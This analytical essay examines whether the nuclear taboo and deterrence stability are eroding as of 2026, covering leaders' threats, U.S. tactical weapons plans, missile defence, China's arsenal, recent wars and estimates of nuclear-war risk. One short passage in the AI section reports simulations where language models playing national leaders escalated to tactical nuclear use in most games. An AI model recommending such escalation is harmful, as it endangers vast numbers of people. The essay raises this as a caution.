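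Trump did not mention nuclear weapons, and his other threats that week concerned conventional bombing. But conventional bombs could hardly destroy a country of 90 million people in a night, so it was reasonable to wonder whether he meant nuclear ones. New Lines Magazine's *The Last Temptation of Trump at the End of a Failed War*, written that day, called a nuclear strike improbable because commanders would probably resist and allies would object. It argued that the danger was gradual escalation, in which each extreme act makes the next seem less drastic. It also noted that Trump had said in 2016 that he would "never, ever" rule out nuclear weapons.

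Another of its examples is more ambiguous. According to Peter Baker and Susan Glasser's book on his first term, Trump suggested to his chief of staff, John Kelly, that the United States could use a nuclear weapon against North Korea and blame someone else. If true, this shows little moral aversion to nuclear use, but the wish to hide responsibility suggests that he expected others to condemn it. Tannenwald reached a similar conclusion about Nixon.

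Trump later rejected nuclear use against Iran on at least three occasions:

| Date in 2026 | What Trump said | The reason he gave |
|---|---|---|
| April | Nuclear weapons "should never be allowed to be used by anybody" | A general prohibition |
| 31 August | "What a stupid question" | Iran was already "totally defeated militarily" |
| 15 October | "I wouldn't use nuclear. We don't have to." | The United States did not need to |

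Al Jazeera described Trump's October remark to the news site Newsmax as the first time he had explicitly ruled out a nuclear strike on Iran, in an article republished by the Dominican Republic Post as *Trump rules out using a nuclear bomb on Iran* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with earlier reports. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump dismisses possibility of using nuclear weapon against Iran* describes the August exchange and adds that Trump had already said in April that he would not use one. Nicastro (2026), in *Iran War Day 186*, reported on 1 September that he had ruled it out. Some journalists may not have counted his August reply because he mocked the question without answering it directly. The October statement was more direct, but it was not his first denial.

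Only the April remark expresses anything like a taboo. In August and October Trump argued that nuclear weapons were unnecessary, as Putin had in October 2022. That argument is reassuring only while the speaker thinks the war is going well enough. It may also understate the speaker's aversion to using nuclear weapons, since a president who wants to look strong has reason to present restraint as a result of victory.

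In the October interview, Trump also answered questions about reports that his administration might drop the GBU-43/B, the "mother of all bombs", on Iran. He would not say whether he had authorised it, but insisted it was "not nuclear at all". The bomb contains about 8.5 tonnes of explosive, so the newest American nuclear bomb is roughly thirty times as powerful even at its lowest setting, 0.3 kilotons. The exchange fits both Schelling's clear line between nuclear and other weapons and Tannenwald's warning that this line makes other destruction look acceptable. Trump used the word "nuclear" to mark what he would not do, while discussing another round of attacks. In April more than 100 American legal scholars and military lawyers had publicly warned that attacking Iran's civilian infrastructure on the scale he threatened would be a war crime.

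### The Pentagon's search for limited options

The US Defense Department has been carrying out a nuclear strategy review, which it announced in March 2026 and has not published. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary who leads it, described its aims at a conference on 5 August. According to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026), he wants "rationally employable, limited options" that would give the United States an advantage without uncontrollable escalation. This probably means more types of tactical nuclear weapon, with shorter ranges and smaller yields.

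Colby argues that a smaller nuclear option would make the American threat more credible. Without one, a president in a regional war with China, for example, might have to choose between a massive nuclear strike and none. Colby warns that the massive strike could cause a catastrophe out of proportion to the dispute, but considers it more plausible that the president would refuse to order it. An enemy who expected a refusal would not be deterred. If Colby is right, having a smaller option would make the United States less likely to have to carry out its threat.

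He also reportedly wants to put less weight on "damage limitation", the requirement to be able to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can fire them. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) supports that change. A country that expects a strike on its nuclear forces has a reason to fire them early, and the requirement has increased the number of American and Russian weapons for decades. But the association strongly opposes more tactical weapons, which it thinks would increase the risk of nuclear war. Cirincione (2026), in *Donald Trump Will Soon Have New Ways to Start a Nuclear War*, argues that the Pentagon's secret plans would make such a war far more likely.

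The two sides disagree mainly about whether a nuclear war could stay small. Biden told donors in October 2022 that he did not think anyone could easily use a tactical nuclear weapon without ending up with Armageddon. Colby thinks there is a chance of managing the escalation, at least with better options. Nobody has fought a limited nuclear war, so experience cannot settle the question. Sanger watched a simulation in which Russia succeeded in splitting NATO by exploding a nuclear weapon. That suggests why a leader might be tempted to try limited use, but a simulation cannot show how real governments would respond.

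The review is more worrying for its effect on the norm than on any immediate decision. Colby and the head of Strategic Command, Admiral Richard Correll, said that official US policy on when to use nuclear weapons would not change. They gave little indication of whether the new options were meant for first use or retaliation. Options meant only for retaliation would be compatible with a norm against first use. But the argument that some nuclear weapons are rational to use resembles Dulles's in the 1950s, and a president with more small options would have more to reject if a war were going badly. The survey experiments by Slovic and colleagues suggest that a smaller strike can also look more acceptable next to a larger one.

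Congress may go further than Colby. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would authorise new air- and ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons. The navy already plans to deploy a nuclear cruise missile at sea by 2032. Some Republicans dislike the other half of Colby's plan, which gives large strategic forces lower priority, so the United States could end up with more weapons of both kinds.

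### Test explosions

In October 2025 Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing, citing alleged tests by Russia and China. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon said the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions. In February 2026 an American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China at the UN's disarmament conference in Geneva of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had used "decoupling", which means exploding a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock waves that would reveal it.

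China denied the charge and called it an excuse for American tests. Putin had already promised "reciprocal measures" if the United States tested. *The Unravelling of the Global Nuclear Order*, from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, reports that the organisation that monitors the test ban, using about 300 facilities worldwide, has not backed the American accusations. A test could still have taken place, since decoupling is meant to avoid detection.

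The treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, no country except North Korea has openly carried out a nuclear explosion since India and Pakistan did in 1998. A new test would not break the norm of non-use, because a test is not an attack. Protests against fallout from tests in the 1950s helped build the norm, but an underground test would spread much less fallout and might not provoke the same reaction. If the United States, Russia and China all resumed testing, they would at least be treating nuclear explosions as a more ordinary part of military competition.

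### The failed treaty conference of 2026

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to have nuclear weapons, bars its other members from acquiring them, and commits all members to pursue disarmament. Members meet every few years to review the treaty. In April and May 2026, diplomats from 130 states met for four weeks in New York but failed to agree on an eight-page final document, making it the third review in a row to end without agreement.

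The main obstacle to agreement was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The United States insisted on the sentence, while Iran refused to be singled out and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, withdrew the text so that neither country would have to veto it in public. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences had also broken down over a single regional issue.

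Viet called a third failure "disastrous" for the treaty. SWP disagrees, pointing out that most delegations were willing to accept even a weak document and afterwards defended the treaty in their closing statements. In its view, the treaty survives because nearly all governments want to limit the number of nuclear-armed states, even when their diplomats fail to agree in New York. That seems more persuasive than judging the treaty by its conferences. However, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still finds the same divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy in November.

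The conference's failure is weak evidence about the norm of non-use, because talks broke down over who may have nuclear weapons, not over whether anyone may use them. Russia's actions during the conference are more relevant. It tested its new Sarmat long-range missile and rehearsed the use of tactical nuclear weapons with Belarus. Its diplomats also tried to weaken references to the humanitarian consequences of nuclear use, which are the basis of the moral case against it.

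SWP sees more danger to the treaty in two longer-term trends: nuclear-armed states using their arsenals to shield wars of conquest, and doubts about American protection of allies. Both give other countries reasons to want their own nuclear weapons. If more countries built them, restraint would depend on more leaders, some of whom might feel little obligation to respect the norm against nuclear use.

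### Do threats wear down the norm?

MP-IDSA argues that explicit threats by world leaders are rapidly eroding the nuclear taboo by making nuclear use seem normal. Hoekema (2026), in *Strengthen the Nuclear Taboo*, similarly sees a growing feeling that nuclear weapons are "normal" weapons that states may or may not use. Events since 2022 give this view some support. Putin's threats brought him benefits, he repeated them after the G20 had called them inadmissible, and he then wrote part of them into Russia's doctrine. Less than four years after the United States organised the opposition to Russia's threats, its president threatened the death of a civilisation.

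Threats are poor evidence of a leader's readiness to use nuclear weapons. They frighten people partly because nuclear use would break so sharply with the past, so a leader can exploit the norm without intending to violate it. If repeated talk of nuclear use had made it seem normal, the effect would probably appear in Russian public opinion, but Smetana and Onderco found no significant change there. Putin's closest advisers may have reacted differently from the public.

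The opposite reading is that the norm passed a severe test. Russia lost a large part of the territory it had seized, to an enemy without nuclear weapons, and still did not use its own. Even countries friendly to Russia objected to its threats, and Putin and Trump both felt they had to deny intending a nuclear strike. If people had come to see nuclear weapons as ordinary, journalists would hardly have kept asking about them, and neither leader would have needed to answer.

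Neither war tested the norm against nuclear use as severely as it seems. In 2022 Russia had to fear a conventional attack by the United States if it used nuclear weapons, and a few small ones may not have achieved much against Ukrainian troops spread along a long front. Its army also escaped the encirclement that worried American analysts most. In 2026 the American army was not facing a disaster, although the United States had little reason to fear nuclear retaliation from Iran and planners might have considered a nuclear weapon for at least one target, the suspected nuclear site deep under the granite of Pickaxe Mountain. American restraint in Vietnam therefore remains stronger evidence for the norm than restraint in either of these wars.

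The two readings also partly concern different norms. The G20 declaration rejected both the use of nuclear weapons and the threat to use them. The norm against threats was never strong, since deterrence depends on threats, and it has clearly weakened as leaders have made threats to support wars of choice. The norm against use has held, but it could eventually weaken too if governments got so used to threats that they stopped objecting to them.

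China's and India's warnings in 2022 are therefore among the more encouraging evidence, and it would be a bad sign if Russia's partners stayed silent after a similar threat. Silence from America's allies after a US threat would also be a bad sign, since their criticism would probably matter more to a US president than Russia's or China's. Their reaction would matter most if the United States were losing a war and the president could no longer say that nuclear weapons were unnecessary.

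## Whether nuclear deterrence is becoming less stable

The norm of non-use can restrain a leader who is losing a war and has time to think. It may do much less to restrain one who believes an enemy is about to destroy the country's nuclear weapons. Peace then depends largely on whether firing first would help. First-strike stability means that neither side would gain by striking first, even in a crisis. It requires that each side can retaliate after the worst attack the other could make, that both know this, and that neither has to fire quickly to keep that ability. In his 1960 article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling wanted forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights flash.

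Many analysts think the conditions for stable deterrence are eroding. They point to more accurate weapons, missile defences, China's nuclear build-up and the end of the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces.

### When striking first looks better

Suppose a leader fears a nuclear attack. Striking first would cost the leader's country F, mainly through the enemy's retaliation. Waiting would cost S if the enemy then struck, and nothing if it did not. If the leader puts the chance of an enemy strike at q, the average cost of waiting is q × S. Striking first therefore looks better when

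q > F/S

Suppose S is 100 units of damage. If the enemy could retaliate with nearly everything it had, F might be 90, and the leader would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that an attack was coming. If accurate weapons and missile defences cut F to 40, anything over 40 per cent would be enough. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even. That range is far below the 90 per cent threshold and includes the 40 per cent one, though he was not estimating the chance of an imminent Soviet first strike.

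The enemy's fears also affect q. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether two rational players could go to war because each feared that the other's fear would lead it to attack, a "multiplier" effect. In an invented example, each side sees a 10 per cent chance that the other will attack out of hostility alone, and each percentage point of fear on one side adds half a point to the other's. Each side's fear then rises to 20 per cent. If each point adds 0.8 points instead, it rises to 50 per cent, which is above the lower threshold. A lower threshold also makes the multiplier stronger, since each side knows that the other needs less provocation to attack.

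The moral and political costs of breaking the norm of non-use belong in F, which makes F larger than a count of surviving missiles would suggest. The formula also leaves out attitudes to risk, because it treats a certain loss of 40 as equal to a 40 per cent chance of losing 100. Many people would rather gamble than accept a certain catastrophe, so leaders may wait even when striking has the lower expected loss. The formula is most useful for showing how a new weapon or policy changes F, S or q.

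### Accurate weapons and better sensors

States have traditionally protected their nuclear weapons by hiding them or by hardening them, such as by putting missiles in concrete silos. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that computers have undermined both methods by making weapons more accurate and remote sensing far better.

Accuracy matters more than yield against a silo. Engineers describe a missile's accuracy by the radius of the circle in which half of its warheads would land. If that radius is 100 metres, a warhead that must land within 100 metres of a silo to destroy it has a 50 per cent chance of doing so. If the radius shrinks to 50 metres, the chance rises to about 94 per cent. Getting the same improvement from a bigger explosion would take eight times the yield. An attacker who fired one warhead at each of 100 silos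 would leave about 50 intact with the 100-metre radius and about six with the 50-metre radius. More silos would survive because real missiles sometimes fail, but the attacker could fire a second warhead at each one.

Satellites, drones and other sensors make mobile missiles harder to hide. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), Lieber and Press warned that preventing nuclear use during conventional wars would be much harder than most analysts believed. A state losing such a war has to worry that the enemy will find its nuclear weapons next, which gives it a reason to use or threaten to use them early.

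Optimists reply that an arsenal can deter even if it is vulnerable. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a chapter published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes their argument that even a small probability of retaliation is a strong deterrent. No attacker could rehearse a strike on the whole arsenal under real conditions. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 missiles, and the chances were independent, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one survived. But the chances would not be independent if the attacker had broken into the enemy's communications and knew where every missile was.

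Better counterforce weapons therefore probably matter most against small arsenals. Podvig cites a Soviet estimate that the Soviet Union could lose most of its mobile launchers and still retaliate heavily. North Korea could absorb much smaller losses.

### Missile defence

A missile defence that a large attack would overwhelm can still reduce stability, because it might stop the few missiles that survive a first strike. If six of 100 missiles survived, as in the example above, a defence that could stop ten might stop all of them. The attacker's F would then be close to zero, at least in theory. Russia and China therefore have reason to worry about American defences, even ones that could never stop a full-scale attack.

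In January 2025, President Trump ordered a national missile defence system, now called Golden Dome, to protect the United States from every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system broadly matching the order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, the CBO's version would have 7,800 armed satellites that could destroy up to ten long-range missiles launched at almost the same time. The system could fully engage a North Korean attack, but a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm it.

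The Pentagon's own plan seems more modest. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, put its cost at $185 billion over ten years. In September 2026 he said it would give priority to defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Decapitation means a surprise attack on the country's leaders. The first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing defences, and the second, due by 2035, would add new technology.

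The most contested part is a fleet of satellites that would ram missiles while their engines are still burning. The satellites circle the Earth in low orbits, so only a few are near a launch site at any moment. Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculated how many the United States would need. An interceptor's reach is its speed multiplied by the time between its release and the end of the missile's burn. An interceptor that travels at 4 kilometres per second and is released 30 seconds after launch can reach 640 kilometres if the missile burns for 190 seconds, but only 280 kilometres if it burns for 100 seconds. The number of satellites needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the reach, so halving the reach roughly quadruples the number.

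| Target | Release after 15 seconds | After 30 seconds | After 45 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mobile North Korean missiles, 100-second burn | 3,830 | 5,646 | 9,141 |
| 110 Chinese silo missiles, 190-second burn | 22,985 | 27,319 | 33,007 |
| 34 Russian Sarmat missiles, 245-second burn | 2,420 | 2,646 | 2,906 |

These figures are based on one interceptor per missile, with no spares. The fast-burning North Korean missile is hypothetical. The Russian figures are low partly because they allow interception up to 100 seconds after the engines stop, by which time a Sarmat would have released most of its warheads. For comparison, Starlink, the largest existing satellite network, has about 10,500 satellites.

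Estimates of how many interceptors are needed differ widely because they depend on how much time people have to decide whether to fire. According to *The "Golden Dome"*, the abstract of a talk to the American Physical Society, stopping ten missiles would take 40,000 interceptors, about five times the CBO's number. Lair and colleagues think the CBO assumed a release time of around 15 seconds, which would leave people almost no time to decide. They warn that such a system might attack peaceful space launches or research rockets. Shooting down a research rocket could be dangerous during a crisis, though it would not start a nuclear war by itself.

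Supporters of Golden Dome, such as the Atlantic Council (a Washington research institute), argue that cheaper launches and better electronics have made a layered defence feasible and that North Korea or Iran might not be deterred in the usual way. They also want it to defend against Russia and China. The Arms Control Association's *Dome of Delusion* argues that a defence aimed at Russia and China would push both countries to build more nuclear weapons.

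Protecting leaders and command centres from a surprise attack lowers S, the harm from being struck first. If F is unchanged, this raises the threshold for striking first and gives a president less reason to hurry. A defence that could intercept the Russian or Chinese missiles left after a US first strike lowers F and has the opposite effect. Other governments can't easily tell which purpose an interceptor serves, and Guetlein's priorities could change with the next administration.

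Russia and China could respond with extra warheads, faster-burning missiles and decoys, which Lair and colleagues regard as effective and fairly harmless for stability. They worry more about attacks on the satellites with lasers, missiles, explosive "space mines" or a nuclear weapon in orbit. Satellites also provide early warning, so an attack on them could look like the start of a nuclear war and would leave leaders less able to find out whether it was.

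### China's larger and faster force

China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it has about 600 warheads, with more in production. The US Defense Department expects more than 1,000 by 2030, although it also reported slower production in 2024 (Breaking Defense, 2025). China has built about 320 silos in three fields and has probably loaded more than 100 of them.

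In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) argues from Chinese sources that China's leaders have always sized their nuclear force according to who they thought the main adversary was, and that they built the force of the 1980s against the Soviet Union. If so, China is now applying an old strategy to a different and more capable opponent, and its expansion would not necessarily continue until it matched the American arsenal. Many people in Washington instead think China is abandoning minimum deterrence, the policy of keeping just enough weapons to retaliate, and is racing towards parity with the United States.

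A larger Chinese force could make a first strike against China less attractive. Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that considering surprise attack can reverse the usual case for limiting missiles. Suppose an attacker could destroy nine missiles in ten. A force of 30 would have three left, which a small missile defence might stop, while a force of 300 would have 30 left, so the attacker would risk heavier retaliation. This is probably part of the reason for China's new silos, since China has long worried that the United States might be able to disarm it.

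The greater danger may come from how quickly China could fire. China is developing what the Pentagon calls an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which is close to launch on warning. The evidence includes the fast satellite warnings, the loaded silos and rapid launches in December 2024, according to Erickson's (2025) summary of the Pentagon's report. Gorgoń (2026) argues in *Launch on warning* that China's sensors and chain of command reveal more about its changing doctrine than its growing number of warheads does, and that the consequences for stability are worse than the warhead count suggests.

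The ability to launch on warning would make an attack on China's silos less sensible but a false alarm more dangerous, as it does for other states. Schelling wrote that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane, and that for a given budget, guarding against one error usually makes the other more likely. The United States and the Soviet Union had many false alarms while they learned to run such systems. Chinese officers may have to learn the same way, and outsiders know little about what checks they use.

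Mixing conventional and nuclear missiles makes warnings harder to interpret. Erickson notes that the Pentagon now thinks China has fielded a conventional version of the DF-27, with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres. American satellites could detect a DF-27 launch but not whether the warhead was nuclear.

The Chinese and US governments also seem to misunderstand each other. Zhao (2026) argues in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* that widening gaps in perception now shape their nuclear relationship more than deliberate strategy does. Schelling's multiplier works through such gaps, because each side acts on what it thinks the other intends.

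### Three powers and no treaty

In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) describe China's rise as creating "nuclear tripolarity", in which there are three leading nuclear powers instead of two. Three countries cannot each have as many warheads as the other two combined, so a race for that kind of parity would never end. For example, if the United States had as many warheads as Russia and China together, Russia could equal the United States and China together only if China had none.

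Whether the third power upsets stability therefore depends on what each country wants its weapons to do. If the United States wants only to be able to retaliate, it needs enough surviving warheads to inflict unacceptable damage on each rival, and it may already have them. If it wants to destroy its rivals' weapons, it needs more warheads with every silo they build. Aiming two warheads at each of China's 320 silos would take 640, more than a third of all deployed American warheads. Adding that many to target China would alarm Russia, which could not be sure where the United States would aim them. Colby's proposal to put less weight on damage limitation would ease this problem.

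A third power could also discourage a first strike. A country that used most of its warheads against one rival would be exposed to the other, which adds to F. But the country would have two possible attackers to watch. If it judged that each had an independent 10 per cent chance of attacking, it would put the chance of at least one attack at 19 per cent. If a submarine fired a missile at it, it might not know at first whose submarine it was.

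New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each until it expired on 5 February 2026. It counted each bomber as carrying one warhead, which is one reason independent estimates of deployed warheads are higher. The treaty also provided for inspections and data exchanges, but inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The two governments had therefore lost much of their information about each other's nuclear forces before the treaty ended.

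Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a successor to the treaty. After the six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that there was no dialogue. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

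Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control negotiations. China has consistently refused to join three-way talks on reductions, on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

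Without limits, the quickest way to expand an arsenal is to put more warheads on existing missiles. This can make striking first more tempting. Suppose it takes two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses two missiles to destroy one. If every missile carries four, one missile can destroy two, along with the eight warheads on them. Extra warheads on submarines are less of a problem because submarines are hard to target.

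Neither country appears to have begun a large expansion of this kind. *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), a report for Russian state media, describes a complaint in July by Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva that the United States was ready to return stored warheads to its forces and to convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. But he accepted that the United States was not yet talking about directly increasing its number of warheads. So far the treaty's expiry has mainly left each side less certain about the other's plans, which could increase q in a crisis even if neither side added warheads.

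### What would survive a first strike

Submarines are the main reason to think that these changes have not made a successful first strike possible against the largest nuclear powers. The United States has 14 submarines that carry long-range ballistic missiles, and several are normally at sea. If an enemy destroyed every American silo and bomber and all but one of those submarines, the remaining submarine could still have 80 to 100 warheads. Sensors have improved, but there is no public evidence that any country can track all of these submarines at once.

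Russia relies more on mobile land-based missiles, which can leave their bases and disperse in a crisis. An attacker would have to find and hit them before they moved again. But dispersal looks to the other side much like preparation for an attack.

Weapons that survive a first strike are useful only if somebody can order their launch. Counterforce planners therefore also target leaders, command posts and communications. The Soviet Union built Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were killed, and Britain's prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed. Such arrangements make retaliation more certain without forcing anyone to launch on warning of an attack.

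The case that deterrence remains stable is therefore strong for the United States and Russia, since each would still face dozens of warheads after the most successful attack it could plausibly make. China's position is weaker but improving, partly because of the build-up that worries Washington. Stability is most doubtful when one side has a small force, few hiding places and a much stronger enemy, as North Korea does. Its leaders might want to fire early for fear of losing their weapons, and the United States could be tempted to destroy those weapons before they were used.

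### Conventional attacks on nuclear-armed states

Deterrence theorists have long suspected that stability between nuclear forces could make smaller wars more likely, an idea called the stability-instability paradox. If both sides are confident that nobody will start a nuclear war, each can use conventional force with less fear. In the formula, a high threshold for striking first makes limited fighting look safe, but the fighting then raises q.

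On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian bomber bases with drones hidden in trucks that it had smuggled into Russia. One of the bases was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials reportedly thought it had hit about 20 and destroyed around ten. Some of these bombers can carry nuclear weapons, but Russia had been using them to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities.

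Russia's doctrine allows a nuclear response to an attack on military sites if losing them would disrupt its nuclear retaliation. Russia answered with conventional missiles and drones. Most of its retaliatory force was on submarines and land-based missiles, which the attack had not hit, so Moscow had little reason to fear losing the ability to retaliate.

A Ukrainian drone attack in May 2024, which damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia, could have been more dangerous. A country preparing a nuclear first strike would want to disable such radars, so destroying one can raise q even when the attacker has no nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond to that attack with nuclear weapons either, perhaps because it had other sensors and knew that Ukraine was responsible.

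The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was a harder test, because both countries had nuclear weapons. In April gunmen had killed 26 people, mostly tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and the fighting grew to involve aircraft, drones and missiles on both sides. On 10 May Indian missiles hit several Pakistani air bases, including one in Rawalpindi near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire later that day.

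That morning, Pakistan announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, but its defence minister then denied that one had taken place. The announcement may have been a signal to India or to Washington, which was pressing both sides to stop. A Pakistani government adviser later said that officers had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian BrahMos missile carried a nuclear warhead. India had apparently launched the same type of missile by accident in 2022. The adviser had reason to exaggerate the danger, but the missile is supersonic and the distances are short, so the officers cannot have had much longer.

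One reading is that deterrence worked, since the fighting stopped after four days, neither side invaded, and there is no public evidence that either prepared to use nuclear weapons. The paradox supports a more pessimistic reading. India struck deep inside Pakistan, and Pakistan attacked India with missiles and drones, even though both countries have nuclear weapons. Both governments claimed success and may expect to control the next conflict too. If each conflict begins with heavier strikes than the last, one of them could threaten something that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons to defend. It is impossible to tell from one short conflict how far the strikes could go before that happened.

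Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, has attacked two nuclear-armed states. It fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024 and about 180 ballistic missiles that October. During a twelve-day war in June 2025, it fired hundreds more at Israel and, after giving advance notice, struck an American air base in Qatar. It attacked Israel and American bases again in the war that began in February 2026. By November, the United States and Iran had settled into rival blockades around the Strait of Hormuz, according to *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher 2026).

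Neither Israel nor the United States used nuclear weapons. Iran's leaders may have reasoned, as Egypt's apparently did in 1973, that Israel would not use them unless its survival was at stake. Missile defences could weaken stability between great powers, but in this regional war they made restraint easier. Israel and its allies shot down most of the missiles and drones fired at Israel in April 2024, so the Israeli government had more freedom to limit its response.

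These attacks are fairly good evidence that nuclear-armed states will tolerate a lot of conventional damage, more than some of their doctrines imply. They are weaker evidence about first-strike stability, since none came close to disarming the victim. A conventional attack that destroyed a large share of a small arsenal would be a much harder test of this restraint.

### Artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence could affect every term in the formula. Software that analyses satellite images faster could help to find mobile missiles, which lowers F for an attacker. In a warning centre, AI could catch false alarms sooner and give leaders more time, but officers may also trust it too much, whereas Soviet officers in 1983 had learned to doubt their equipment. Leaders might also ask a language model for advice. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, had three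 such models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were much rarer. The officials in Pauly's Cold War games were far more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The models were producing moves in a game, and other models or instructions might give different results, so the games are a reason for caution about using models as advisers but weaker evidence of what they would recommend in a real crisis.

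Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After the Shenzhen summit two years later, Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, The Korea Times reported. The 2024 agreement rules out letting a machine launch nuclear missiles by itself, which neither country is known to want. It does not limit the use of AI to detect an attack, estimate its size or draw up options for a response. A president with less than ten minutes to decide would have little chance to check any of that work.

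## How likely a nuclear war is

Weaker deterrence makes nuclear war more likely, but arguments about stability do not show how likely it is. A new missile defence that doubled a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would matter much less than one that doubled a risk of 1 in 100. Researchers have tried to estimate the risk using the historical record, models of how a war could start, and the judgments of experts and experienced forecasters. Their estimates cover different events, from one nuclear explosion in combat to a war that kills hundreds of millions of people, so two very different figures do not always conflict.

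### What 81 years without use can show

Suppose again that the chance of nuclear use is the same every year. If it were 3.7 per cent, the chance of getting through 81 years without any use would have been only about 5 per cent. Higher rates would make that record even less likely, so statisticians would call 3.7 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound. The usual shortcut for an event that has not happened in that time is to divide three by the number of years, which gives the same figure. The bound is evidence against high rates, but it does not show that the true rate is close to 3.7 per cent.

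A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a single estimate by dividing the number of events plus one by the number of years plus two. With no events in 81 years, that is 1 in 83, or about 1.2 per cent a year. The rule assumes that before anyone looked at the record, every yearly risk from zero to 100 per cent was equally plausible. This is an odd assumption, since it implies an even chance of nuclear use in the first year. Because the record contains no events, the starting assumption has a large effect on the estimate. Another common one, the Jeffreys prior, halves the estimate to 0.6 per cent.

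Laplace's approach gives a 55 per cent chance of at least one nuclear use over the next century, while a fixed risk of 1.2 per cent a year would give 70 per cent. The first figure is lower because Laplace's approach treats the annual risk as unknown, and some of the possible values are very small.

Neither method can distinguish small nuclear wars from large ones. No nuclear weapon has been used in war since 1945, so the formulas give the same figure for a single bomb as for an all-out exchange, although a large war must be less likely than nuclear use of any kind.

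The assumption of a constant rate is also unrealistic. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes a state as going to nuclear war when its inclination to use nuclear weapons rises above its threshold for using them. Both levels change with leaders, international tensions and the norm of non-use. If, hypothetically, the risk had been 1 in 3 in 1962 and 1 in 1,000 in each of the other 80 years, the chance of having no nuclear war would have been about 62 per cent, so the absence of one would be unsurprising. The average risk would have been 0.5 per cent a year, but no single year would have had a risk close to that. A forecast for the next century would depend mainly on how often crises like the one in 1962 occur.

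### Adding the near-misses

Near-misses provide more information than a count of zero wars, but only if someone can estimate how likely each one was to end in war. The Chatham House report lists 13 cases, and Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents. If each of the 13 had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war, the chance of at least one war was about 12 per cent (1 − 0.99¹³).

| Chance that each incident would end in war | At least one war from 13 incidents | At least one war from 60 incidents |
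|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.3% | 6% |
| 1% | 12% | 45% |
| 10% | 75% | 99.8% |

The answer therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured. History gives only a loose upper limit. If the average chance of an incident leading to war had been above about 21 per cent, there would have been less than a one-in-twenty chance of 13 incidents passing without a war. Both 1 per cent and 10 per cent are well below that limit. The disagreement between the Chatham House report and Tertrais over how close these incidents came to war is largely about this number, and Baum and colleagues cite it as their reason for not rating the incidents.

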